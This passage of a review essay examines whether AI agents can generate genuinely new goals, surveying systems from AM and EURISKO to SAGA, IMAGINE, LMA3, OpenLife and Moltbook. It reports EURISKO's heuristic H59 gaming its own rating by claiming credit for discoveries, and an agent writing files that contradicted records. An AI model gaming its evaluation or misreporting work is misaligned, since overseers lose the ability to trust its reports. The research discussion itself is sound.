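All four goals lie outside the original R, which Wiggins called aberration, and he would call this case "productive" because only some of them are valuable. He would advise adding the two valuable goals to R, which makes 62, and adjusting T so that it stops generating goals like the other two. Only R would need to change if all four had been valuable ("perfect" aberration), and only T if none had been ("pointless" aberration).

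The trial works only because learning progress applies to any goal that has a test. If E were a list of scores for the original 60 goals, it could not be used to evaluate goals about symmetry. Wiggins therefore argued that E must be independent of R, or the system will eventually stagnate. He also warned against training T to match R too closely. If the agent learned never to propose anything outside its 62 goals, it would be stuck again once it mastered the two new ones.

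Supporters of the fourth view can accept the first view's claim that the agent has only explored the space of short programs. They care about whether such a search finds anything useful in a reasonable time, which depends heavily on the language in which the agent writes its goals. Douglas Lenat discovered this with two programs designed to find new concepts and new goals for themselves.

### AM and the meaning of its discoveries

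Lenat's first program, AM (1976), started with simple concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for developing them. It kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and worked on whichever had the best reasons in its favour. When it defined a new concept, it could give itself tasks about that concept, so its goals grew in number without Lenat adding any.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced how this led to prime numbers. Under one heuristic, if some examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM defined the overlap as a new concept. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, defined the set of such factorisations, and examined which numbers had them. It then restricted addition to prime numbers, compared the results with the even numbers, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the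 sum of two primes.

Other results looked more impressive than they were. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, and had generalised it to a test for whether they were the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then made lists of the same length identical by replacing every element with the letter T, so a list of three objects became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication on them. Haase objected that AM had found only a special kind of list, and that Lenat had connected it to the general idea of number by naming it.

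Graeme Ritchie, who later refined Wiggins's framework, had already made a broader complaint. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate AI researchers' habit of building impressive systems without stating clearly what theory they embodied. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". For example, the published heuristics did not correspond neatly to the code, which could combine several of them in a single large block. Readers therefore could not tell how much of a discovery came from the simple published rules. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown accepted that there was a real question about "where the meaning really resides" in such a program's concepts.

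It is easy to make the same mistake with goals. An observer might watch an agent line up blocks and report that it now values order, when the agent's test for success only checks that no block touches another. The name of a new goal is weak evidence of what the goal is, so it is better to find out which outcomes the agent counts as success.

AM eventually stalled. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* that AM had been altering short Lisp programs and treating each result as the definition of a mathematical concept. For example, its test for a set of sets checked that something was a set and that all its elements were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for a list of lists, also a sensible concept. This worked because many useful mathematical ideas can be written as very short Lisp programs, so small random changes often led from one to another. As AM built on its discoveries, its definitions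 grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the changes stopped producing anything useful.

Haase thought AM also failed because some of its heuristics could not use their own results. CANONIZE worked only once, because it could do nothing further with its lists of Ts. In Haase's view, a discovery program has to put each new vocabulary in a form it can build on. Suppose a program starts with 12 terms and can join any two. If it can't reuse the pairs as terms, it stops at 66 pairs. If it can, it has 78 terms, which make 3,003 pairs in the next round. Similarly, an agent that acquires a test for symmetry gains much more from it if it can use the test in further goals, such as making a room symmetrical apart from one chair.

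### EURISKO and the rule that took the credit

AM could not change its heuristics, so it used the same rules of thumb for primes as for sets. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts that it could study and alter like any others. Lenat found that the results were terrible at first. Many heuristics contained more than a page of code, and random changes to a page of code nearly always break it. Lenat therefore divided each heuristic into small labelled parts, or "slots". As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, EURISKO began to produce useful new heuristics.

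EURISKO could also define new kinds of slot. When it was designing computer chips, it replaced an overcrowded slot for a device's parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. The new slots drew new distinctions within information it already had. In mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 concepts that both the program and human inspectors rated as interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot, but no powerful new heuristics specific to mathematics.

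EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. It won the American national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. In one practice battle, a tiny lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it. EURISKO made it a rule to include such a ship in its fleet, then began looking for a ship that could destroy one. Nobody had given it that goal, but the goal was instrumental to winning the game, and Lenat had chosen both the game and the aim of winning it. He also reviewed the results every morning, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He divided the credit for the victory 60/40 between himself and the program, and said that neither could have won alone.

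EURISKO came closest to changing its own E in the way it rated heuristics, and this went wrong. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon had a rating of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited until he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture. Other heuristics could have inflated their ratings in similar ways, and since they had access to all of EURISKO's code, they could have altered any safeguard as well. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

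He had also hoped that EURISKO would improve the code that controlled its overall operation, but its changes to that code always caused bugs. It also once adopted a heuristic for deleting every machine-created heuristic. Fortunately, that heuristic was itself one of the first it deleted.

H59 shows that letting a program revise its standard doesn't guarantee that it will find a better one. The ratings were supposed to track how useful a heuristic was, but H59 got a high rating without being useful. Lenat could see this because his own idea of usefulness didn't depend on the ratings. A program that had replaced its whole standard would have had no basis for classifying H59 as a failure.

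### Shorter names for longer ideas

DreamCoder, a more recent program that writes other programs, deals with the problem that stopped AM. It alternates between solving tasks and searching its solutions for recurring pieces. When a piece recurs often enough, DreamCoder adds it to its library as a new function, which it can use in later solutions and functions. This makes long definitions short again and meets Haase's requirement that a program be able to build on its own results.

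Adding functions to an agent's library can greatly reduce the number of sequences it has to search. Suppose an agent writes goals in a language of 20 terms, and a test for symmetry takes 12 terms to write. There are 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, sequences of that length. If the agent has already added two functions to its library, perhaps one that finds the mirror image of a position and one that checks every object, the test might take only three terms. The language now has 22 terms, which gives 22³ = 10,648 sequences of three.

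However, every function in the library is an abbreviation for something DreamCoder could already write, so none is a primitive in the strict sense. The new library changes what the program is likely to find, as in Liapis and colleagues' account of transformation. The researchers also supply the tasks. DreamCoder keeps a function because it helps with those tasks, so a test for symmetry would enter the library only if the tasks already needed something like it.

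### Agents that rewrite their objectives

Many recent systems change themselves to do better at goals that people have set. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture with the explicit aim of improving its future performance. Somebody still has to decide what counts as performance. *Organon* (2026) describes agents that revise their own search methods, which is a change to T in Wiggins's terms. Their final program would have taken first place on a problem from a past programming contest, but the contest's organisers had set the scoring rules.

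SAGA goes further because it changes the objectives. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, start from the problem that scientists rarely know in advance exactly what to optimise. A program that searches for molecules with a high predicted ability to kill bacteria may find some that score well only because the prediction is wrong, or that would be useless as drugs. One part of SAGA searches for molecules that score well on the current objectives. Agents built on language models then examine the results, propose new objectives and write programs to score molecules against them, and the search starts again.

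For antibiotics, the scientists asked for molecules that were active against *E. coli*, had low toxicity and did not resemble existing drugs. In the fully automatic version, SAGA found that its best molecules often contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly, so it wrote a score for metabolic stability and added it to the objectives. Experts later confirmed the score was correct. Without this revision, the search produced molecules that were much less like usable drugs.

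The laboratory results were promising but modest. Du and colleagues made 28 of the molecules. Four of them stopped more than 80 per cent of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that helps drugs get through the bacteria's outer membrane. At the dose needed to stop the bacteria growing, only one of the four had minimal toxicity in both of the human cell lines they tested.

SAGA found a fault in its objectives, produced a new one and used it without human help, which is most of the process that the fourth view requires. But metabolic stability was a means to a better antibiotic, and the scientists chose both the original aims and the measures they used to judge the final molecules. Medicinal chemists also routinely consider metabolic stability, and SAGA could have written a test for it from the start. By the strict definition, SAGA explored a large goal space that its language models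 and programming language already gave it.

A few systems change the standard itself. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) mentions agents that learn to produce their own reward signals, such as self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers and then train on the grades. Training changes how the model grades as well as how it answers, so it may give the same answer a different grade after another round. This changes E, but it isn't obviously an improvement, because the model has only its own earlier judgements to rely on when grading. Developers still choose the grading instructions and check the results on outside tests.

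### Where a new dimension could come from

In all these systems, the terms needed for the new goals were already available in some form. To acquire a new primitive, an agent would need another source. If the goal depends on something the agent can't detect, it needs a new sensor, and Bird and Layzell's accidental radio shows that a sensor can arise without anyone designing it. More often, the information already reaches the agent, but the agent has no term for the pattern.

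Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, offers a mathematical account of when an agent should add such a term. Each experience is a list of numbers, or vector, and the agent's concepts are the directions in which it can describe experiences. Whatever it can't describe is the residual. The agent tries to minimise

L = (sum of the squared lengths of the residuals) + λ × (number of dimensions)

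where λ is the cost of having one more dimension. Suppose it has two experiences, (3, 4) and (1, 2), and can describe only the first number in each. The residuals have lengths 4 and 2, so their squares add up to 16 + 4 = 20. Adding the second dimension removes all of this. If λ is 10, the new dimension is worth having. If λ is 25, it isn't.

The best new dimension is the one that removes the most squared error. A dimension that removes none of the error only adds to the penalty, so the agent always rejects it. Amornbunchornvej therefore argues that imagination can't produce new concepts out of nothing. It can help only if imagined experiences contain an unexplained direction that real ones did not, or if they add to an error that was too small to justify a new dimension.

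The second of these is questionable. In Amornbunchornvej's example, a single experience leaves a squared error of 4, which is too little to justify a new dimension if λ is 10. The agent then imagines the same experience twice more, which raises the total to 12. That is enough to justify the dimension, but the agent has learned nothing new about the world. It could acquire almost any concept by replaying one odd event often enough, unless something limited how much its imagined experiences counted.

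A further difficulty for goals is that Amornbunchornvej's rule finds patterns already in the agent's experience, whereas people often want things precisely because the world doesn't contain them yet. Suppose the room contains 20 objects, and somebody arranges them symmetrically every night. The concept of symmetry would be useful for describing the room, because the agent could work out the positions of ten objects from those of the other ten. To make a goal from this new dimension, the agent would only have to pick a value on it to aim for. But if the room is almost never symmetrical, the concept explains almost nothing, and under this rule the agent should reject it.

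Other agents are another source. Luke and Cronin discuss agents that share their ways of seeing a problem. Colas and colleagues have developed the idea most fully for goals, in a programme they call "Vygotskian" after the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He argued that children first learn certain ways of thinking by talking with other people, and only later use them on their own. Similarly, an autotelic agent could learn goals from people who describe what it has done.

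Earlier, the agent could make the room symmetrical by accident without registering this as success. Now suppose a person is watching and says "that's symmetrical" whenever it happens. The agent can train a neural network to distinguish the rooms that prompted the remark from those that did not. The network is a new test, and the phrase is a way of representing the goal. The agent may even gain a primitive, if none of its existing terms could express what the network responds to. It can also combine "symmetrical" with other words it knows and aim for "symmetrical chairs", which nobody has ever mentioned to it.

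An agent can also draw goals from human culture, beyond the people it meets. Books, games and instructions describe a great many things that people have wanted, including many that would not help describe the agent's own surroundings. A language model has learned much of this. It can suggest a symmetrical room without ever having seen one, but the agent needs a way to test for symmetry before symmetry can become one of its goals.

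### Whether a borrowed end is new

If a person teaches the agent to aim at symmetry, the goal is new to the agent in one sense, because it could not aim at symmetry before. But Boden defined a P-creative idea as one that is new to the person "who generated it". The girl who compared sleep to knitting without having read *Macbeth* thought of the comparison herself. If she had read the play and quoted it, the line might still have been new to her, but she would not have been creative. An agent that receives a finished test for symmetry is like the girl quoting the play, because its goal space has changed but somebody else did the creative work.

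Teaching is rarely so complete, though. Suppose the person only says "lovely" on three occasions when the room happens to be symmetrical. Each time, the room also has the same number of objects on the left as on the right, and the agent guesses that this is what "lovely" means. It now has a goal that its teacher never had in mind. The agent generated the test itself in response to the teacher's prompting, so there is a good case for calling the goal P-creative even though it rests on a misunderstanding. Something similar probably happens whenever children work out for themselves what adults mean by "fair" or "polite".

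Whether the goal is also a new end depends on what the agent took from its teacher. One agent might value approval and arrange the room evenly because this earns praise. If the teacher left for good, that agent would have no reason to continue. Another agent might adopt the teacher's standard, as far as it could infer it, and judge rooms by that standard. It would keep arranging the room after the teacher left, even with no praise to gain and nothing more to learn.

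The second agent has changed its E, though its designer must have given it some rule for deciding whose standards to copy. On the third view, that rule is the agent's real goal. But the rule may only explain how the agent came to care about even rooms, just as replication explains why an animal gets hungry.

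## What goal-generating agents have produced in experiments

Researchers have built agents that learn goals from a teacher's remarks. They have also run language models without giving them a task, in one case for about twelve weeks. The older agents are weaker, but their designs are easier to understand. The newer language models do far more, which makes it harder to tell whether any of them has left the goal space it started with.

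### Goals made from a teacher's words, 2020–2023

One of the earliest experiments with goal-generating agents is still among the most informative, because its designers listed every goal the agent could achieve. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called IMAGINE that acted in a simple two-dimensional world. Each scene held three objects from a stock of 32 types, such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. The agent could move around, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies.

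IMAGINE started with no goals. After each attempt, a simulated caregiver described what the agent had done, in sentences like "you grasp red door". The agent adopted these descriptions as goals and trained a neural network to recognise when each had been achieved.

It then made up further goals by swapping words. If it knew both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so "grasp green tree" gave it "grow green tree". Of the 256 achievable goals, the caregiver never mentioned 64. Word-swapping produced 136 sentences that the caregiver had not used, including 56 of those 64. Most of the rest were impossible ("grow red lamp") and a few were nonsense ("grasp red blue thing"). Agents that practised their imagined goals had an average success rate of 0.76 on the 64 unmentioned goals, compared with 0.51 for agents that imagined none.

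The best example is growing plants, which need water. The caregiver never described this goal, but did describe growing animals, which accept food or water. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often. Once it was aiming to grow them, its neural network provided a working test for the goal by rewarding the agent only when it brought water, and the agent gradually changed its behaviour.

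The agent imagined new goals by swapping words in sentences it had heard, so the caregiver's vocabulary limited which goals it could imagine. The researchers kept the word "flower" out of everything the caregiver said. The agent could detect flowers, since its input included the type of every object, but it could never imagine "grasp red flower". *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes the imagined goals as systematic recombinations of known sentences, so in Boden's terms they are combinational. The agent's goal space did grow whenever the caregiver used a new word, but the caregiver was responsible for that change.

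IMAGINE had almost no evaluation rule (E). It chose goals at random, giving known and imagined goals equal weight, and did not filter out impossible ones. Pursuing impossible goals had the benefit of making the agents experiment more. They kept bringing food and water to the furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll. Agents that imagined only achievable goals showed no such increase.

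Teodorescu and colleagues gave the teacher even more control. In a text-only kitchen, their agent adds a goal only when a "social peer" program says that the agent has achieved it, so the agent's goals converge on the peer's list. They found that the peer has to be selective. If it mentions every achievement, trivial details fill the agent's memory and the agent fails to make harder discoveries. The peer thus sets the limits of R and, by selecting which achievements are worth mentioning, performs much of the function of E.

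### Goals written by language models, 2023–2024

A language model removes the limit on vocabulary. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) introduced LMA3, which replaced the scripted caregiver with ChatGPT in another text-only kitchen. ChatGPT described what the agent had done in each episode, judged whether it had reached its goals, and proposed new goals by combining two to four that the agent had already achieved.

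LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes, while the researchers had written 69 by hand for the same kitchen. This comparison overstates the variety of LMA3's goals, because "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" would count as two. Still, some of its goals used ideas, such as "waste food", that were missing from the kitchen's vocabulary.

The agent explored and combined goals within R, which never changed. "Waste food" is therefore not a transformation, even though nothing in the kitchen's descriptions mentions waste. ChatGPT was part of the agent from the start and supplied both the words for a goal and the test of whether the agent had achieved it. The researchers call the resulting set of goals "virtually unbounded", since it includes everything that language can express.

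The goals were also less varied than the number 9,000 suggests. All the complex goals that ChatGPT proposed involved preparing a recipe. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen, which is plausible because it contained only furniture, tools and ingredients. Replacing 11 simple examples in ChatGPT's instructions with 11 more elaborate ones, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", also produced a lasting increase in the variety of goals. The agent had no learning-progress measure to choose between goals, so E consisted mostly of ChatGPT's judgments about what was worth describing or attempting.

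ChatGPT's tests were also unreliable. In a check against human judgements of 100 episodes, it counted 9 per cent of failures as successes and 9 per cent of successes as failures. The error rate may well be higher for a vague goal like "waste food" than for "slice a yellow potato".

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write tasks as code. The model first proposes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, based on which earlier tasks a simulated robot has mastered or failed. It then writes a Python program that creates the scene and calculates the reward. Different programs can set opposite goals in the same scene. For example, one might reward the robot for hitting a moving target with a ball, while another might penalise any contact with the target. Before the robot starts training, the model compares the new task with the most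 similar earlier ones and discards it if the difference is not interesting.

R consists of every task that a Python program can set up in one physics simulator, so only a change of simulator could add much to it. Faldor and colleagues hope that later versions will modify the simulator or write a new one. E is what the model has learned from human writing about what people find interesting. Whether a particular task counts as interesting depends on what is already in the archive, but the standard stays the same. The robot does not choose or judge the tasks, so the goals belong to the system as a whole. They are mostly exploratory, with new tasks building on old ones.

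Davidson and colleagues used their participants' 98 games to build a generator of new ones. It learned from these examples to score how plausible a program was as a game, then searched the formal language for programs that scored well and differed from one another. Human raters could not distinguish its games from the participants' as long as they came from parts of the language where participants had also made games. This search was exploratory, because the researchers had fixed R when they designed the language and the participants' games determined E.

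### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents on six language models, three times each, without giving them a task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its input for the next. The agents could store notes and message a human operator, but they could not run code.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. Szeider ran the models at settings with little randomness, which could make repeat runs more alike, but Grok 4 produced all three patterns even at the least random setting.

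One of the o3 runs began with ant colonies, which find good routes by following chemical trails. The agent proposed adding "negative pheromones" to mark routes to avoid, turned this into a search algorithm, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code step by step and found four bugs. This self-directed work is impressive. It is also combinational, since the agent itself compared negative pheromones to the penalties used in reinforcement learning. The agent could not test whether its algorithm made fewer mistakes, so it did not fully have reducing mistakes as a goal.

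Some of this behavior was at least partly prompted. The instructions told every agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose proactively what to explore. When one Gemini agent asked the operator about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them", and the agent then picked emergence as its first topic. Szeider attributes the three patterns to the models' training data and architecture. No one specified R in advance, and E consisted of these instructions and whatever preferences the models had acquired in training.

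*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes the tasks that a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, chose over several unsupervised runs. The model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect numbers and square numbers. These are common exercises in the text that such models learn from. It explored nearby files only if its instructions encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones.

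The agent also repeated tasks, mainly because it sometimes failed to record in its memory that it had finished one, so it proposed the same task in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers had it write down the task, the action and the outcome together. Better notes change T but not R. Suggestions from a user also changed what the agent did next, but it did not save them and soon lost them. The paper gives no counts, so it is hard to say how often any of this happened.

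The largest study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), placed ten models in simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward coverage for the next quarter. The agents could read and write files, and the records contained problems that needed attention, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were open-ended ("Do what you want."). The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7 per cent. When asked for a short summary instead, they produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs.

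Giving the agents something worth working on did not significantly increase how often they produced something. In a nearly empty set of folders, the same models had done so in 16.0 per cent of runs. Kozachek and Srivastava also checked whether agents noticed the problems in the records. Nine of the models named at least one problem in 72 per cent of open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3 per cent. In Wiggins's terms, these goals were already within R and T had reached them, but nothing in E led the agents to pursue them, so adding new kinds of goal to R would not have helped.

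In 32.4 per cent of the runs across all ten models, the agents said they needed an instruction. They had no way to ask for one, so the study recorded this as inaction.

These figures do not establish a limit on what current agents can do, because most of the ten models were small or cheap and Claude Sonnet 4 dated from May 2025. In a later set of runs, the researchers replaced Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the problems in 87 per cent of its runs, compared with 3.1 per cent for the other nine models. However, it wrote files that contradicted the records in 35 per cent of its runs.

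Szeider's agents all stayed active, while most of Kozachek and Srivastava's did not. The two studies used different models and different set-ups. Szeider told the agents that all activity had to come from them and kept feeding their own plans back to them. How much initiative an agent seems to have therefore depends partly on how strongly it is told to show initiative. Szeider sorted the runs by activity, and Kozachek and Srivastava counted what the agents produced, but neither study looked for new kinds of goal.

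### Twelve weeks on the open internet

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave goals more time to change by leaving six agents running on the internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had long-term memories and public accounts. Each had a budget for language model calls, and running out of money counted as death. Nobody assigned the agents daily tasks.

An agent called uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another, liv, made animations out of text characters. A third, sami, published a book of essays, and a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. Music, animation and essays are all familiar forms, so these goals look exploratory. People also prompted some of the goals. For example, sami built a small game largely because someone on a forum had asked for one.

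The agents' attempt to prove their identity to one another is a better candidate for something new. They wanted to distinguish an agent that had been running continuously from a person typing prompts into a model and passing on the results. Their solution was for established agents to sign a digital fingerprint of each other's memories. People already vouch for encryption keys in a similar way, so the method combines known parts. The purpose is more unusual, because people rarely have to prove that nobody is operating them. The goal is also testable, since an agent can check whether a signature is valid. But it was instrumental, because the agents wanted the proof to know whom to trust.

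The agents could also change part of E. Each agent had files describing who it was and how it should act, which it read every time it woke up. A language model assessed the agent's recent experiences in words and proposed changes to its policy when the same lesson recurred. The agent could adopt or ignore these changes. This goes beyond a fixed formula like learning progress, but on the third view, the underlying standard would still be the model's judgement and the need to stay within budget. Masumori and colleagues did not test whether, after a rewrite, an agent would accept goals that it would have rejected before.

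Masumori and colleagues assigned the agents no task, but they still steered the experiment. The software they started from described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals. In late April, they replaced this description with "artificial life, living in the real world". The number of unprompted messages from the agents rose steeply afterwards. The researchers made other changes during the same period and say they cannot cleanly separate emergence from the effects of the new description.

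The project's ideas also reached the agents. The researchers call what they are studying "living AI", and sami's book is titled *Living AI: 20 Essays*. Liv animated artificial life models. The researchers created accounts for the agents, repaired faults and added tools, often at the agents' request. From 9 May they also paid a basic income of $15 a day, because no agent had earned enough to keep itself going. They concluded that a language model that is good at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding the problems that matter for its own survival.

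### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), it has more than two million registered agents and no human users. It seems a promising place to look for goals that no person supplied, because so many agents talk to each other there.

People are much more involved than that description implies. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write configuration files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some people also got round the checks meant to keep humans out and ran spam campaigns. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the network's first three and a half days, acknowledges that some of the content may have come from humans or simple bots. An agent can also be instructed to act independently. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed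 AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), one agent's rules grant it "FULL autonomy" and then include the instruction "better to engage than stay silent".

Agents do not always follow their configuration. *MoltNet* (2026) tracked 148,000 agents over a month and found that their posts matched their stated personas only weakly. The match weakened as agents interacted more, and an agent's posts drifted further from its persona after one of them attracted many upvotes. One might take this as a sign that the agents were acquiring goals their owners had not given them.

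*Form Without Function* (2026) suggests that an agent that strays from its persona may just be reverting to its underlying model's habits. When the instructions to agents changed, firm limits altered their behaviour overnight, but the agents largely ignored softer guidance. Some traits, including a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, stayed the same throughout, and the paper attributes these to the models. Posts also reveal only what an agent talks about, which may not match the outcomes it treats as success.

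### Changing the rules while the task stays fixed

The transformational mode in *Universe of Thoughts* changes the assumptions behind a solution but keeps the task fixed, which is the opposite of giving an agent no task. The model proposes new assumptions, keeps only those that preserve the original task and its main difficulty, and then looks for solutions under them.

One test task was to design traffic control for a one-lane bridge. Another was to design an electricity tariff that reduces peak demand without cutting off critical uses, and a third was to increase contact between social groups. Ten PhD students rated the answers. The scores below are averages of novelty and usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

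| Method | Bridge | Electricity | Social groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformational, with GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Exploratory, with GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Combinational, with GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Best of four other methods with GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The transformational mode came first on the bridge and tariff tasks, but each method produced only ten answers per task, so small gaps mean little. On a benchmark of 100 scientific hypothesis-writing tasks, using the model Qwen3-14B, it ranked sixth of seven methods and won 17.3 per cent of its comparisons, while the exploratory mode came first with 32.7 per cent. The judge preferred the full transformational method to a version without the rule-changing step 54.2 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

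The model struggled partly because it sometimes found a useful change of rules but failed to work out the consequences. When the researchers made it spell out a consequence in some of these cases, its average rank improved from 7 to 2.5.

The paper attributes the better results to the clear objectives of the bridge and tariff tasks, which help the model distinguish useful rule changes from useless ones. The fixed task in effect serves as E, as getting out with the lights off did for Gizzi and colleagues' robot, but an agent that revises its own goals has no fixed task to check its changes against.

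### Few studies say where the agents started

To recognise that an agent has left its goal space, researchers need to know what the space contained. For IMAGINE, Colas and colleagues could list every sentence that word-swapping would produce, and none of them describes where one object is relative to another. If IMAGINE had tried to "grasp any animal left of the door", they would have known at once that it had left the space. It never set itself such a goal, and they suggested adding such relations to the language themselves.

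LMA3 and OMNI-EPIC have the opposite problem. Their designers described the goal spaces but made them so broad that hardly anything the systems could produce would fall outside them. If LMA3 had generated the goal of a symmetrical kitchen, it would still have been within the space, because ChatGPT could describe it and try to judge it.

Nobody recorded which goals the untasked agents' models could already state and test when their runs began. When o3 turned to ant colonies, or uro to music, the model could probably have set itself that goal from the start. The OpenLife agents are even harder to assess because the researchers kept adding sensors and tools, so a new goal might have depended on a recently added tool.

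## Observable signs of a transformed goal space

Suppose three agents in identical rooms each try to make their room symmetrical for the first time on day 50. The first has always written its goal tests in a general-purpose programming language, and has only now come up with a test for symmetry. The second uses the same language, but its search could not have reached symmetry until it changed its search method on day 49. The third could not test for symmetry until it acquired a new primitive on day 49. Only the third agent has transformed its goal space, but a list of the goals each agent has pursued would look the same.

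### Whether the output is enough

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that "we just need the output" to tell which of Boden's three kinds of creativity an agent shows. Observers can judge only what a creator produces, and they can classify it by how it surprises them. A painting that varies familiar paintings is less surprising than one that breaks with them. The output includes an agent's individual actions as well as its finished product, since either can be creative without the other. For example, a chef may invent a new way to cut carrots and still serve an ordinary stew.

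Geraint Wiggins had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2006. He compared the same three events: a find that was difficult but always possible, a change of technique, and a change of the membership rules. He wrote that from the outside they are "probably often indistinguishable". Surprise does not help to tell them apart. Wiggins considered it a property of the person who receives a work, and someone who had only seen the agents touch, lift and push things would be equally surprised by all three.

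Franceschelli and Musolesi rely on information that the output alone does not provide. They count a product as novel if it seems unconventional for its author, which an observer can judge only by knowing what the author did before. They class GPT-5.2's physics formula as extrapolation because of how the model found it. They also doubt that an agent can transform a space by making its own tools, since a language model writes those tools.

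Collecting more of an agent's output does not show for certain which rules produced it. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) describes a customer in a record shop who wants "grey music" and explains the term only by naming songs. After each song, the assistant forms a new hypothesis about the rules of the genre. However many songs the assistant suggests, the customer can't be certain that they are both using the same rules, because different rules can agree on every song so far. Somebody who studies an agent's goals is in the customer's position. Suppose all 40 of the goals that an agent pursued before day 50 concerned single objects. The agent may have been able to test only single objects, or it may have been able to test anything and not yet tested relations between objects.

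Evidence about how an agent arrived at a goal helps when researchers can get it. They can read a small agent's goal space from its code, as Colas and colleagues could with IMAGINE. Nobody can do this with a large language model, because its weights do not come with a list of the goals it can represent and test for. Asking the model how it arrived at a goal such as symmetry only produces more output. Researchers have therefore proposed signs that rely on comparing the output with something else, such as a description of the agent written beforehand.

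### A description that no longer fits

Peter Cariani, whose argument about new sensors supports the second view, proposed one such comparison, which he called emergence relative to a model. An observer watches a device and builds a model that predicts its behaviour. If the device later departs from those predictions, and the observer can make the model accurate again only by adding to it, then something has emerged relative to the original model.

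The most informative behaviour for inferring an agent's goals is where it stops and what it corrects. An observer who has watched an agent for 49 days might model it as choosing a verb, a colour and an object. When the agent pushes the red ball, the observer therefore predicts that the agent will stop once the ball has slid. On day 50, the agent pushes the ball, pushes it back, and then nudges it a few centimetres at a time until it lies exactly opposite the blue ball. To predict where the agent will stop, the observer has to add a variable for the relative positions of objects.

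*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to grade such revisions using two layers of description. A model describes a particular system, and a meta-model supplies the concepts for building such models. A change is variation if the model already covers it, innovation if the model needs a new item that the meta-model has the concepts for, and emergence if the meta-model itself needs a new concept. In biology, a finch with a slightly larger beak is variation, a new species is innovation, and the first multicellular organism is emergence because it adds a level of organisation.

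Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, keeps the three grades but gives them names closer to Boden's. In a simulation of evolving creatures, Taylor's examples are limbs of an unfamiliar length, walking where there had only been slithering, and flight where there had only been movement over the ground. The same scheme fits the room:

| What the observer has to change | Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | Example in the room |
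|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | variation | exploratory | the agent lifts the green cup for the first time |
| the model | innovation | expansive | the agent acquires a new verb, "turn" |
| the meta-model | emergence | transformational | the agent aims at a relation between objects |

Boden's combinational kind has no row of its own because Taylor counts recombining existing components as exploratory. Taylor's middle grade is useful for goals because it separates "turn" from symmetry. Under the strict definition, both would count as transformations because each changes a rule.

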